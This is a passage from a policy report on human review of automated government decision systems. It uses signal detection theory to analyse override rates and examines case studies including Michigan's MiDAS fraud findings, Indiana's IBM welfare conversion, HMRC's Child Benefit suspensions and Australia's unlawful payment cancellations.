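Workers could agree with the corrected model and still be wrong about the children, so De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what happened after the investigator's visit. In the same 11-to-15 band, investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had apparently found families who needed help and whom they would have missed by relying on the displayed score.

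They could do this because they had information that did not pass through the faulty calculation. They had heard the call, and they had the access and time to check the county's records, which still held the correct history even when the model received zeros. They had also done the job before the score existed, so they knew how to interpret raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers who start after the tool arrives may never learn how.

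The study is retrospective, so it cannot establish which of these conditions mattered most. But they fit the previous section's argument that reviewers help most when they have information the system lacks. The Los Angeles caseworkers, by contrast, had only the question, the suggestion and their memory.

It is tempting to conclude that the call workers detected the fault. They probably didn't. Among families who should have had a mandatory flag, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. That is what one would expect if they had read the file and formed their own view, without ever suspecting that the number was a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers might have noticed the glitch if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score, which implies that they hadn't. A worker who sees "previous referrals: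 0" beside a thick file has something to report. (The researchers add that such a summary might also have persuaded workers that they needn't open the file.)

So reviewers corrected many individual cases, but the fault kept producing wrong scores. The previous section described similar quiet repairs, though these reviewers may not have known they were repairing anything.

### What an override rate can tell an agency

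Based on the hotline figures, workers overrode 34% of the flags marked mandatory, and 43% of those that the fault had produced. Officials in Poland overrode their software far less often. From 2014, it sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help a job centre could offer them. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that officials changed the profile in fewer than one case in 100.

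The Polish figure may reflect automation bias, but a perfect reviewer would also have changed only one profile in 200 if the software had been right 99.5% of the time. A high override rate is just as ambiguous. According to Green, American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, usually to detain him, and this has led to more detention and wider racial disparities.

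Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, or how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her willingness to object. An override rate combines the two. Measuring them separately requires H, the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and F, the share of right outputs she rejects. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. (This d′ is unrelated to the d in the warning model.) A d′ of zero means that she rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate. Her reluctance to object is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, and a higher c means that she needs stronger evidence before she will overrule the system.

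Suppose three officials each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected (of 50) | Right ones rejected (of 950) | Override rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Reluctance (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25 | 19 | 4.4% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Bram | 42 | 137 | 17.9% | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Carla | 2 | 42 | 4.4% | about 0 | 1.7 |

Anna and Carla have the same override rate, but Anna catches half of the errors, while Carla rejects cases at random. Anna and Bram are equally good at distinguishing correct decisions from incorrect ones, but Bram objects more readily, so he catches 17 more errors and makes 118 more mistaken objections. A manager who told Anna to be more critical would be asking her to review more like Bram. For Anna to catch 42 errors, as Bram does, while still making only 19 mistaken objections, the agency would have to give her better information.

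Whether Bram or Anna is the better reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which concerns community health workers in India, argues that accepting a wrong answer is much worse there than rejecting a correct one. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, but one who accepts a wrong answer may give a patient the wrong dose. In a benefits office, Bram's habits would do little harm if an objection only sent the file to a colleague for a second look, but a great deal if it stopped the payment.

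The same analysis applies to the Los Angeles results. On easy questions, caseworkers departed from about 15% of the right suggestions and at least 30% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of at least 0.5. The last two figures are minimums because a caseworker can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong answer. The caseworkers could tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but far less well than Anna.

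An agency can calculate its override rate from its own logs. To calculate H or F, it also needs to know which outputs were wrong, so someone has to examine the cases again, as Michigan's unemployment agency eventually did with its automated findings of fraud. Setting a target for overrides can do harm. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. Carla could meet that standard by rejecting more cases at random.

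### Changing the reviewer's task

The best-supported change is to have reviewers decide before they see the output. Green cites experiments, including his own with Chen, in which asking for a preliminary decision improved the results, but it does not fully solve the problem. In *To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024), participants answered questions from the American law-school entrance test and then saw a language model's advice, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time. Participants got 36% right on their own and 46% after the advice. They would have got 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it. Copying the advice every time would have got them about 50%, so deciding for themselves when to follow it slightly lowered their scores.

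Having officials decide first also helps detect faults, because it records what they thought before the software could influence them. If 40 officials independently put a certain kind of claim at €130 and the program puts it at €30, the disagreement shows up in the data even if all 40 then accept the program's figure. But officials who have to decide every case from scratch save little time by having the software, so agencies will probably want to do this only for a sample.

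Agencies often require written reasons, but usually only from reviewers who disagree with the system. Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval, and some other places also require a written justification. Green lists both among the measures that researchers have yet to evaluate properly. In signal-detection terms, a form required only for objections makes reviewers more reluctant to object but no better at spotting mistakes. Agreeing takes less work, which matters when they are busy. Also requiring a short reason for a random sample of agreements would reduce that difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that gives this idea some support, since it found that people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias. Written reasons can also help expose a fault in the system. If nine workers write that the score seems to leave out an earlier case, someone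 who reads all nine forms will have a good idea of where to look.

More time should help reviewers when they have something to check a suggestion against. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, and they list time to inspect the records as one of the conditions that helped the call workers. In Los Angeles, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with a suggestion and 38 without, so they did not spend extra time checking the suggestions. But giving them five minutes would probably not have changed much without a policy manual to consult.

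So far, training and explanations have done little to help reviewers catch a system's mistakes. According to Green, automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output, and explanations can increase their trust in a wrong recommendation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants predicted people's incomes or whether they would reoffend. Adding a language model's written analysis to an algorithm's prediction made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, or to how often they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the prediction. Practice may not help either. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers the exact passage of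 policy behind each of a chatbot's answers so that they can check it, and are now testing whether this works. This is more promising than a general explanation because it gives the reviewer a source other than the chatbot.

None of these measures shows an agency how good its reviewers are. To find out, it could plant recommendations it knows to be wrong in the normal work and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using machines that occasionally add the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag. The Los Angeles experiment was in effect such a test, since experts had verified the answers and the researchers controlled the suggestions. An agency could run a version of it every few months. It would have to intercept the planted cases before they affected anyone, and also include recommendations it had confirmed as right, so that a reviewer couldn't get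 a perfect score by rejecting everything.

An agency has to plant a fairly large number of errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. If a reviewer catches three out of ten, her true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If a team catches 30 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 21% to 40%. Even a large test can include only the errors the agency has thought of. Reviewers who reliably spot a wrong date of birth may still miss a formula that treats weekly fees as monthly ones.

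### Green's case against relying on reviewers

After surveying 41 policy documents, Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm because it makes a bad system look acceptable. Twenty-three of the documents were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare. All ten of the risk-score documents presented the official's discretion as a safeguard. Policies on "meaningful" oversight generally call for a reviewer who is free to disagree, understands the system and considers all the relevant information. Green responds that people who are free to disagree usually do it badly, that explanations don't improve their judgement, and that they keep relying on the system even when told not to.

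He also thinks the task is unreasonable. An agency typically buys a predictive model because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to say when it is wrong. When something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a plainly mistaken facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had said the software was wrong 96% of the time.

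Green instead proposes the institutional oversight described earlier, in which an agency must justify using an algorithm in writing and get public approval. The agency would first have to show that the algorithm is suitable. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it wanted to rely on human reviewers, it would have to test how well people oversee the algorithm, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff used the system.

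The hotline study is the most obvious objection to Green's view, and he gives it only half a sentence. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from it. They say that since faults like this one are always a risk, designers should focus on helping people find and correct mistakes. The disagreement is partly about which evidence to trust. Most of the research behind Green's view comes from experiments in which reviewers had little information of their own, while the hotline is a single agency with experienced staff and unusually good records. Both views can be right, and Green's demand for evidence would let a service like the hotline keep its reviewers if they did well in tests.

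Others would keep human oversight and regulate its quality. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the European Union's AI Act to require tests of whether oversight works, which is close to what Green asks of agencies. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that European law says too little about how good the oversight must be and doesn't give overseers a proper role in how organisations govern their systems. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, would leave enforcement to American courts, which would defer to an agency only if it had audited its AI systems against set standards. The agency would also keep a file on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions.

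Approval in advance would have missed the fault in the Allegheny hotline's system. The fault lay in how the live database answered the model's queries, so a test on historical records would have given the right scores, and experiments with reviewers would have used those scores. The continued monitoring that Green proposes might have found it, but he mainly wants to monitor racial disparities in overrides and the effect on officials' sense of responsibility. Someone would have had to collect the cases where workers investigated a family despite a low score and compare the history in the files with the figures that the model had used.

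## What happened when the same programme ran with more and with less human handling?

Governments seldom run two versions of a programme to find out which makes more mistakes, but three have done something similar without planning to. Michigan let a computer decide some accusations of benefit fraud by itself and sent others to an investigator. Indiana replaced local caseworkers with remote processing in some counties and kept them in others. In Britain, HMRC included a safeguard when it piloted travel-data checks on Child Benefit, then dropped the safeguard for the rollout. Unlike the experiments on reviewers, these cases involve real claimants and staff doing their normal work. But none compares people working alone with software working alone, and in all three, something besides the amount of human handling also changed.

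### Michigan: fraud findings with and without an investigator

From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud by claimants and impose penalties. MiDAS decided some cases alone and passed others to an investigator, so the comparison is between software alone and software followed by a person. The agency stopped the fully automatic decisions in August 2015 and later re-examined the findings from those 22 months. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

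The investigators' cases came out much better, but 44% is still very high for accusations that a person had handled. A progress report from that May, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps to explain it. By then the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases that had involved staff to some degree, and had reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding came from averaging the claimant's wages over a whole quarter.

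Suppose a roofer earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses his job, and claims benefit for the other seven weeks of the quarter. His employer reports $7,800 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $600 a week, so he appears to have worked in every week he claimed for and hidden it. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

Staff and software therefore had the same fault, like the officials in the warning model who all check decisions against the same mistaken manual. An investigator who accepted averaging as the agency's method would have found nothing wrong with the roofer's case. Of the cases with staff involvement that the agency had re-examined by May, it reversed about 34% because of averaging and about 13% for all other reasons. Some of the other reversals were based on information that staff had lacked or had not gone back to. In 15% of the reversals, the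 agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5%, the information had arrived after the decision and was on file.

Most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Wage records can suggest an overpayment, but they are poor evidence of intent. The agency also reversed the averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get, so some of the reversed cases may have been real fraud.

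The gap between 85% and 44% may not be entirely due to the investigators, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. If MiDAS mainly decided cases where the claimant had not answered the agency's questions, part of the gap is due to missing information, and an investigator with the same information might have done no better. If MiDAS decided the clear cases and referred the doubtful ones, the investigators had harder cases and the gap understates their contribution.

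The figures also cover only cases that ended in a penalty, so they leave out everyone an investigator cleared. They could therefore make investigators look much less accurate than they were. Suppose the computer's suspicions were wrong 85% of the time in both groups, and investigators never cleared a guilty claimant. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, investigators would have had to clear about 86% of the innocent people referred to them. Without a count of the cleared cases, nobody can tell whether this happened.

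The better-known reversal rate for Michigan's computer-only findings is 93%, which comes from the first cases the agency reviewed. In December 2016 it announced that it had reversed 20,965 of 22,427 such findings. If these are all among the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,768, which brings the overall rate down to 85%. The division between computer-only cases and those with staff involvement had probably changed as well. In May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, but in August it counted only 22,589 that had gone to an investigator, although the total under review had grown from roughly 50,000 to 62,784. Some cases first counted as having staff involvement may later have been counted as computer-only. The 85% rate is the better figure for the period as a whole.

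The claimants had not appealed in any of the 62,784 cases. Another 4,955 cases went through appeals, about 7% of the total and close to the 5% complaint rate assumed in the warning model. The agency reversed about 44,000 of the unappealed findings, or 70%. Most people with good grounds to appeal therefore never did, and an agency that judged MiDAS by the number of appeals would have missed nearly all the harm.

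The appeals that people made also did not lead the agency to the pattern by themselves. A judge who overturned a finding settled only one claimant's case, as the appeals officer in Ines's city did. The agency could also explain its losses by saying that hearings often brought out facts it had not seen before. This was often true, but it let the agency treat each loss as new information about a claimant, when it could also have been information about MiDAS.

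Lawyers who defended claimants were better placed to notice the pattern, because they saw the same unsupported accusation in case after case. In April 2015 claimants and their lawyers sued the agency in federal court, and the automatic decisions ended four months later. Sander Levin, who represented a Michigan district in Congress, pressed for a review of past cases. When the agency announced the review's final results in August 2017, it thanked Levin, the state legislature and "others who called attention to problems". If the lawsuit marks the date of recognition, time to detection was about 18 months and time to stop was about four. The lawyers must have recognised the pattern somewhat earlier, so the first figure is probably too long and the second too short. The review covered 49,910 people and took another two years to finish, and the agency was then still refunding more than $20.8 million.

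### Indiana: what happened when caseworkers left

Caseworkers in Indiana's welfare offices used to have their own lists of families, whom they met in person and guided through their applications. State officials thought this was inefficient and feared that close relationships between caseworkers and families invited fraud. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM, and about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the company's call centres.

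People now applied online or by telephone. Their documents went into a computerised queue, where workers picked up separate tasks, and a client who rang twice spoke to two different people. State officials still made the final decisions on eligibility, so people were involved throughout, but no one knew a family's whole case any longer. One missing document was enough for a refusal, and the client could not tell from the notice what the mistake was.

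IBM's system reached 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. The other 33 of Indiana's 92 counties, including Indianapolis, kept their caseworkers. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) used this split and administrative records on nearly three million recipients to estimate how the new system affected enrolment in food stamps (SNAP), cash assistance for families (TANF) and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

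Their method, known as difference-in-differences, takes the change in enrolment in the converted counties and subtracts the change over the same period in the others. In its simpler form the model is:

log(y_ct) = μ_c + λ_t + βD_ct + γX_ct + ε_ct

Here y_ct is enrolment in county c in month t. μ_c gives each county its own normal level, λ_t accounts for anything that affected all counties in the same month, and X_ct accounts for changes in population. D_ct is 1 once a county has the new system and 0 before, so β is roughly the proportional change that the system caused. ε_ct is the variation the model doesn't explain. A second version estimates a separate effect for each quarter before and after the change.

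The comparison is valid only if enrolment in the two sets of counties would have moved in parallel without IBM's involvement. The converted counties were smaller, poorer and more rural, but food-stamp enrolment in both sets had risen and fallen together for the previous 18 years, through more than one recession. Wu and Meyer left out Indianapolis's county and Lake County, near Chicago, because they considered them too different from any converted county to serve as a comparison.

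| Programme | After one year | Average over three years | Four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | −15% | −10.1% | −3% (could be chance) |
| Cash assistance | −24% | −19.0% | no difference |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2.8% | −2% |

The Medicaid estimates are the least certain. IBM converted whole groups of counties at once, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for similarities between neighbouring counties, the short-run fall in Medicaid was no longer statistically significant. The falls in food stamps and cash assistance remained significant at the 10% level, a fairly lenient standard.

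Enrolment probably fell more in some programmes than in others because they made people prove their eligibility more often. Cash assistance required it every six months, food stamps every six to twelve, and Medicaid usually once a year. Each renewal was another chance to lose a document. Wu and Meyer tested whether cash recipients were instead less able to cope, by looking at people who had been on all three programmes before the change. Over three years, enrolment in this group fell by 11.5% for cash, 4.2% for food stamps and almost nothing for Medicaid. The same people lost one benefit and kept another, so the difference lay mainly in the programmes' procedures.

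The fall in enrolment may have been partly intended, since one aim of the contract was to combat fraud and some of those who left may have had no right to the money. But those who dropped off food stamps in the converted counties had incomes 7.9% lower than those who left elsewhere, and were 5.1% more likely to have a disability in the household. This is hard to reconcile with a system that was removing fraudulent claimants. The burden of applying mostly deterred better-off people, so new recipients were poorer too. These two effects partly cancelled out, and the average recipient became slightly poorer. An official who looked only at the average would have concluded that help was now going to needier people, and would have missed the disabled and very poor families who were losing it.

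Comparison with the unconverted counties showed losses that the converted counties' own totals partly hid. In the first 12 counties converted, the share of people on food stamps fell by 10% within six months, an obvious drop. In the next 47 it fell by 3% or less, because the recession was pushing more families to apply. If enrolment holds steady in one county while it rises by 12% in similar ones, about 11% of the people who should be on the rolls are missing, yet nothing in that county's figures looks odd. Medicaid enrolment never dropped sharply in any county, but it grew more slowly where IBM was in charge.

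Nobody had to wait until 2023 for this comparison. Wu and Meyer got nearly identical enrolment results from county totals, which came from the state's own welfare agency, as from the confidential individual records. An analyst there could have made a rough version in the spring of 2008, before or soon after the second group of counties switched over. (A conversion in stages makes such a comparison possible, but someone has to make it.)

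Clients had noticed the problems much sooner. Tens of thousands of their calls to the new centres went unanswered, but a client whose notice gave no reason could hardly tell whether she or the system had made a mistake. The agency's growing backlog was also a warning. It rose from about 11,000 documents in December 2007, two months after the start, to nearly 283,000 by early 2009, and the state converted another 47 counties during that time.

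Officials had recognised the problem by January 2009, when they stopped the expansion because of poor performance, so time to detection was 15 months or less. Stopping the expansion did not help the 59 counties that already had the system. The state asked IBM for an improvement plan in March, agreed its terms in July and decided to end the contract in December, so time to stop was at least 11 months. Caseworkers then returned to local offices in a mixed system. Wu and Meyer take the dates mostly from court papers in the lawsuit between Indiana and IBM, including the state's complaint, and Indiana had an interest in how its response was portrayed.

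The comparison cannot isolate the effect of automation, because Indiana introduced remote processing, a private contractor, poorly trained operators and less tolerance for missing papers all at once. A better-run call centre might have done far less damage. The estimates could also be too low. More than two-thirds of the agency's staff moved to IBM, while the converted counties held just under half of the caseload. If this left the other counties short-handed and reduced their enrolment too, the gap between the two groups understates the loss.

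### Child Benefit: the check that HMRC dropped

Staff were involved at every step of HMRC's travel-data checks, which flagged families who had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each decision to suspend a payment. The difference between the pilot and the rollout was what those staff knew.

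The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen Child Benefit claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Experienced compliance officers then looked each person up in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) payroll records. This took some judgement, because a gap in wages might mean that someone had emigrated or just changed jobs, and an occupational pension doesn't show that the recipient lives in the UK. The officers removed 527 people who were evidently still working in the UK. Other checks, such as for claimants who had died or were already under enquiry, removed another 79. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence. Of these, 61% turned out to be ineligible.

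HMRC had planned to use experienced tax-credit staff for the rollout, but they were not released in time, so it used temporary workers. The temporary workers could not carry out the payroll check, and in May 2025 a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff decided to move it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risk. The same workshop lengthened the form for people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries to 14 pages and 73 questions. HMRC also accidentally extended the period covered by the matching from 12 months of absences in the pilot to the past five years, and found this out only after the rollout had begun.

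Between August and October 2025 HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries under these rules. The National Audit Office compared the two versions by counting every match HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed. HMRC suspended the payments of someone it later found eligible in 34% of matches in the pilot and 59% in the rollout. People whom a simplified payroll check later cleared make up 22 points of that 25-point rise. Dropping the check therefore accounts for most of the extra harm, although the longer time window may also have contributed. HMRC attributes the lower share of ineligible cases to its later decision to accept confirmation by telephone, which probably made eligibility easier to prove.

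### Warnings in the pilot

The pilot gave HMRC most of the information it needed. The Home Office had advised from the start that travel data could not establish where anyone lived, because they include bookings by people who then cancelled or missed the flight. The payroll check had removed one match in eight, but 39% of the people who still lost their payments in the pilot were entitled to them. HMRC compared the other 61% with its usual Child Benefit enquiries, which found fraud or error in half of cases, and took the result as confirmation that suspending payments at once was justified.

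The pilot also missed the problem with the Irish land border. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, suggested to MPs that the sample had been too small, since it had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland. This explanation is weak. In the rollout, 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants, or 90%, were eligible. If even three-quarters of the 140 had been eligible, compared with 46% of all the pilot's matches, the difference would have been much too large to be chance. The payroll check and the shorter time window might have hidden some of it, but 140 cases were probably enough to reveal the problem to anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately.

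### Who noticed, and what HMRC did next

HMRC became aware of the problem in mid-October, about ten weeks after the first suspensions. Claimants were ringing in growing numbers and MPs were taking up their cases. Newspapers and the Treasury Committee also raised the issue at about the same time. The total number of formal complaints about Child Benefit had not risen, so a manager who watched only that figure would have missed the problem.

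Judging by the telephone figures, HMRC could have noticed sooner. In the week of 11 August, the third week of the exercise, it handled only 85 calls, but these equalled 10% of the enquiries then active. In the week of 13 October it handled 2,156 calls, or 13%. The call rate had therefore reached about three-quarters of the October level before HMRC increased the volume of enquiries more than tenfold. HMRC expected some calls, but it had set no targets for claimants' experience and so could not tell a normal rate from an alarming one. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a minister's written answer to an MP, confirms that HMRC had arrangements for compliance teams to give feedback every week. It does not address the MP's question about whether the teams had raised the wrongful suspensions.

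HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, so its time to stop was about two weeks, much faster than Michigan's or Indiana's. But the week of 20 October was the busiest of the exercise, with 5,240 new enquiries. According to HMRC's unaudited weekly figures, around 5,600 of the 23,794 suspensions, nearly a quarter, came after it had realised something was wrong.

It then trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It let other claimants confirm by phone that they still lived in Britain, apologised, and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people.

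HMRC's defence rests partly on the scale of Child Benefit, which goes to about 6.9 million families. Fraud and error cost an estimated £270 million in 2024–25, much of it because people don't report a change such as moving abroad. HMRC thought the alternative, regularly asking every family to confirm its eligibility, would be worse than a "small additional administrational burden" for the few it would wrongly question. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) records Dan Tomlinson, the Treasury minister, telling the Commons in November that "a very small number" had lost their benefit incorrectly. That is fair as a share of all families, since roughly 14,400 people is about 0.2%, but it is about 60% of those whose payments HMRC stopped.

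### How 71% eligible became 40% ineligible

In January 2026 John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants, or 71%, by the end of December. He said just under 5% had been found ineligible. In March he told the committee that about 40% had been receiving Child Benefit incorrectly.

Timing explains part of the change. When Marks gave the first figures, about 5,600 enquiries were still open, mostly because the claimants had not replied. People who live in Britain and have just lost their Child Benefit tend to reply quickly, while people who have emigrated may never see the letter. The eligible cases therefore closed first, and the ineligible ones closed together in January and February when the deadlines ran out.

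But timing cannot account for all of it. If 17,048 people had been eligible, at most 28% could have been ineligible, even if every open case had gone against the claimant. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the March letter, explains that the January figure was also wrong because HMRC had included cases it had assessed for risk but never opened. Marks (2026) set out the corrected figures month by month in a letter to the committee that September.

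| Position at | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, as reported in January | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 |
| December 2025, as later corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The correction cut the number of people counted as eligible in December by more than 4,000. Over the next two months the number of eligible people grew by 900, while the number found ineligible grew by 8,600. By July HMRC had found 39% of the closed cases ineligible. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), a call for evidence open until July, still gave the uncorrected January figure of over 70%.

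The 39% could be too high or too low. HMRC counts people who never replied as ineligible, but some of them may have been entitled to the money and missed the letter or gave up on the form. By the end of April, HMRC had reversed its decision for about 300 of them after they asked it to reconsider. HMRC also accepted a telephone call as proof from many claimants, so it probably reinstated some who had in fact left. Checking a random sample of each group would show how large these errors are, but HMRC has not done this.

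### The second rollout

HMRC resumed opening enquiries in March 2026, at 50 a week, rising to 100 from the second half of April. It again checked payroll records first. Staff also removed Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and children born after the absence. The Home Office added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, so that someone who flew out and came back by sea no longer appeared to have stayed away.

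The most important change for claimants was that HMRC now kept paying them while it asked its questions. A claimant had a month to reply before HMRC suspended payments, and another month before it made a final decision. During this period, which HMRC called "hypercare", a separate team checked how every case was handled, and staff rang and texted claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters. HMRC could therefore hear about problems from people who would not have called to complain.

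In the September letter, Marks accepted that HMRC had made errors and said it would carry out all of the National Audit Office's recommendations. The exercise had by then left hypercare, and HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July. Of the roughly 650 it had closed, almost half were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. Marks takes this as evidence that the exercise continues to find many ineligible claims. It is too early to compare the two rates, because HMRC had closed fewer than one in six of the new cases and early closures were misleading in the first rollout, when the share found ineligible was 8% at the end of December before rising to 39%.

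Marks also expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million first estimated. HMRC proposes to recover some of the shortfall by searching a longer period of travel history, as it did by accident in the first rollout. It says that this time it will exclude absences from before the claimant's Child Benefit award began.

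## Who noticed first when automated systems went wrong, and how long did it take?

Lawyers noticed the pattern in Michigan, state officials acted on the problems in Indiana, and at HMRC the warnings came from callers, MPs and the press. Three cases are too few to show how such problems usually come to light, so researchers have tried to collect many more.

The broadest study is *Automating Public Services* by Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, for the British foundation Carnegie UK. They looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They asked researchers and campaigners for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and found 61 cases. Agencies had put the system into use in only 31 of them. Another 18 were advance bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial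 recognition, and the other 12 ended during development or after a pilot.

| Factor in the decision to stop | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy or fairness | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

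The factors overlap, with an average of about 2.4 per system once a few rarer ones are included. The table counts reasons for stopping a system, so the first row doesn't show that agencies usually catch their own mistakes. An agency that drops a system because it doesn't work may have learned that from a newspaper. Among the 31 systems already in use, 17 cancellations involved critical media coverage, and 18 followed a government review or a legal challenge. Redden and colleagues add that in many cases journalists were the first to reveal that a system existed.

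The figure for legal action overstates the role of the courts. In nine of the 19 cases, city councils passed ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing. In another, a state, presumably Indiana, sued IBM after deciding to end its contract with the company. That leaves at most nine cases in which a lawsuit or formal complaint stopped a system.

A list of cancelled systems also can't show what distinguishes them from systems that survived criticism. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) partly addresses this by including both. Its researchers coded public information on 40 systems, and counted a system as abandoned if people with authority over it had decided to stop developing or using it because of actual or potential harm. Whether and how fast a system was abandoned depended on factors such as how much the public knew about it, how visible the criticism was and the applicable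 regulations. The delays varied widely even among the three cases for which the researchers drew timelines. One of these, Jordan's Takaful, which allocates cash transfers, was still in use when they wrote.

### Faults that leave no public record

Collections like these miss faults that staff find and fix quietly, which makes agencies look worse at detecting errors than they are. They also miss faults that nobody ever finds, which makes agencies look better than they are.

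Suppose 100 systems each have a fault. Staff find 60 of the faults after a month, outsiders find 20 after a year, and 20 are never found. If three of the staff's discoveries and 16 of the outsiders' become public, a researcher will find 19 cases. Outsiders will have discovered 84% of those cases, but only a quarter of all the faults found. The average time to detection will be about ten months for the public cases, compared with less than four for all the faults found, and both averages exclude the 20 undetected faults that are still causing harm.

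The missing information can be hard to get. Rotterdam used an algorithm to select welfare recipients for investigation from 2017 to 2021, but the public did not get a full account of how it worked until 2023. According to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), reporters negotiated for a year to get the model file and other technical documents. They got the training data only because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts.

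Studying a single system whose faults have been investigated thoroughly, including the ones its own staff found, can reduce the problem. One such system is Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who miss compulsory tasks.

### Australia: "must" becomes "may"

The framework dates from July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy, private employment providers set most job seekers' tasks and record failures, and Services Australia decides on financial penalties. A job seeker enters the "Penalty Zone" after collecting five demerits if Services Australia judges them capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third leads to cancellation of the payment. The person then gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply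 again.

After a job seeker's third failure, a Services Australia official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, she recorded the failure, and the computer cancelled the payment immediately. This was lawful until 8 April 2022, when the law change described earlier replaced "must" with "may" and required the official to decide also whether cancellation was an appropriate response. Someone who misses a morning appointment and turns up that afternoon, for example, may have no good excuse but still not deserve to lose four weeks' income. The software did not allow for this second decision, and the officials did not make it.

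The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. An official handled every case, yet the error went unnoticed. The officials answered the question about excuses themselves, so this was not automation bias, in which a reviewer simply accepts the computer's answer. The computer made a separate decision, and nobody had told the officials that this decision was now theirs to make.

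The best early warning came from Services Australia, the agency that would carry out the change, a year before the first unlawful decision. In April 2021 it saw a draft of the bill, asked the department for more detail about the removal of "must", and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting on 27 April, the department replied that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again. Within the department, the policy team assumed that the lawyers understood the automated process, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the effect of the new wording.

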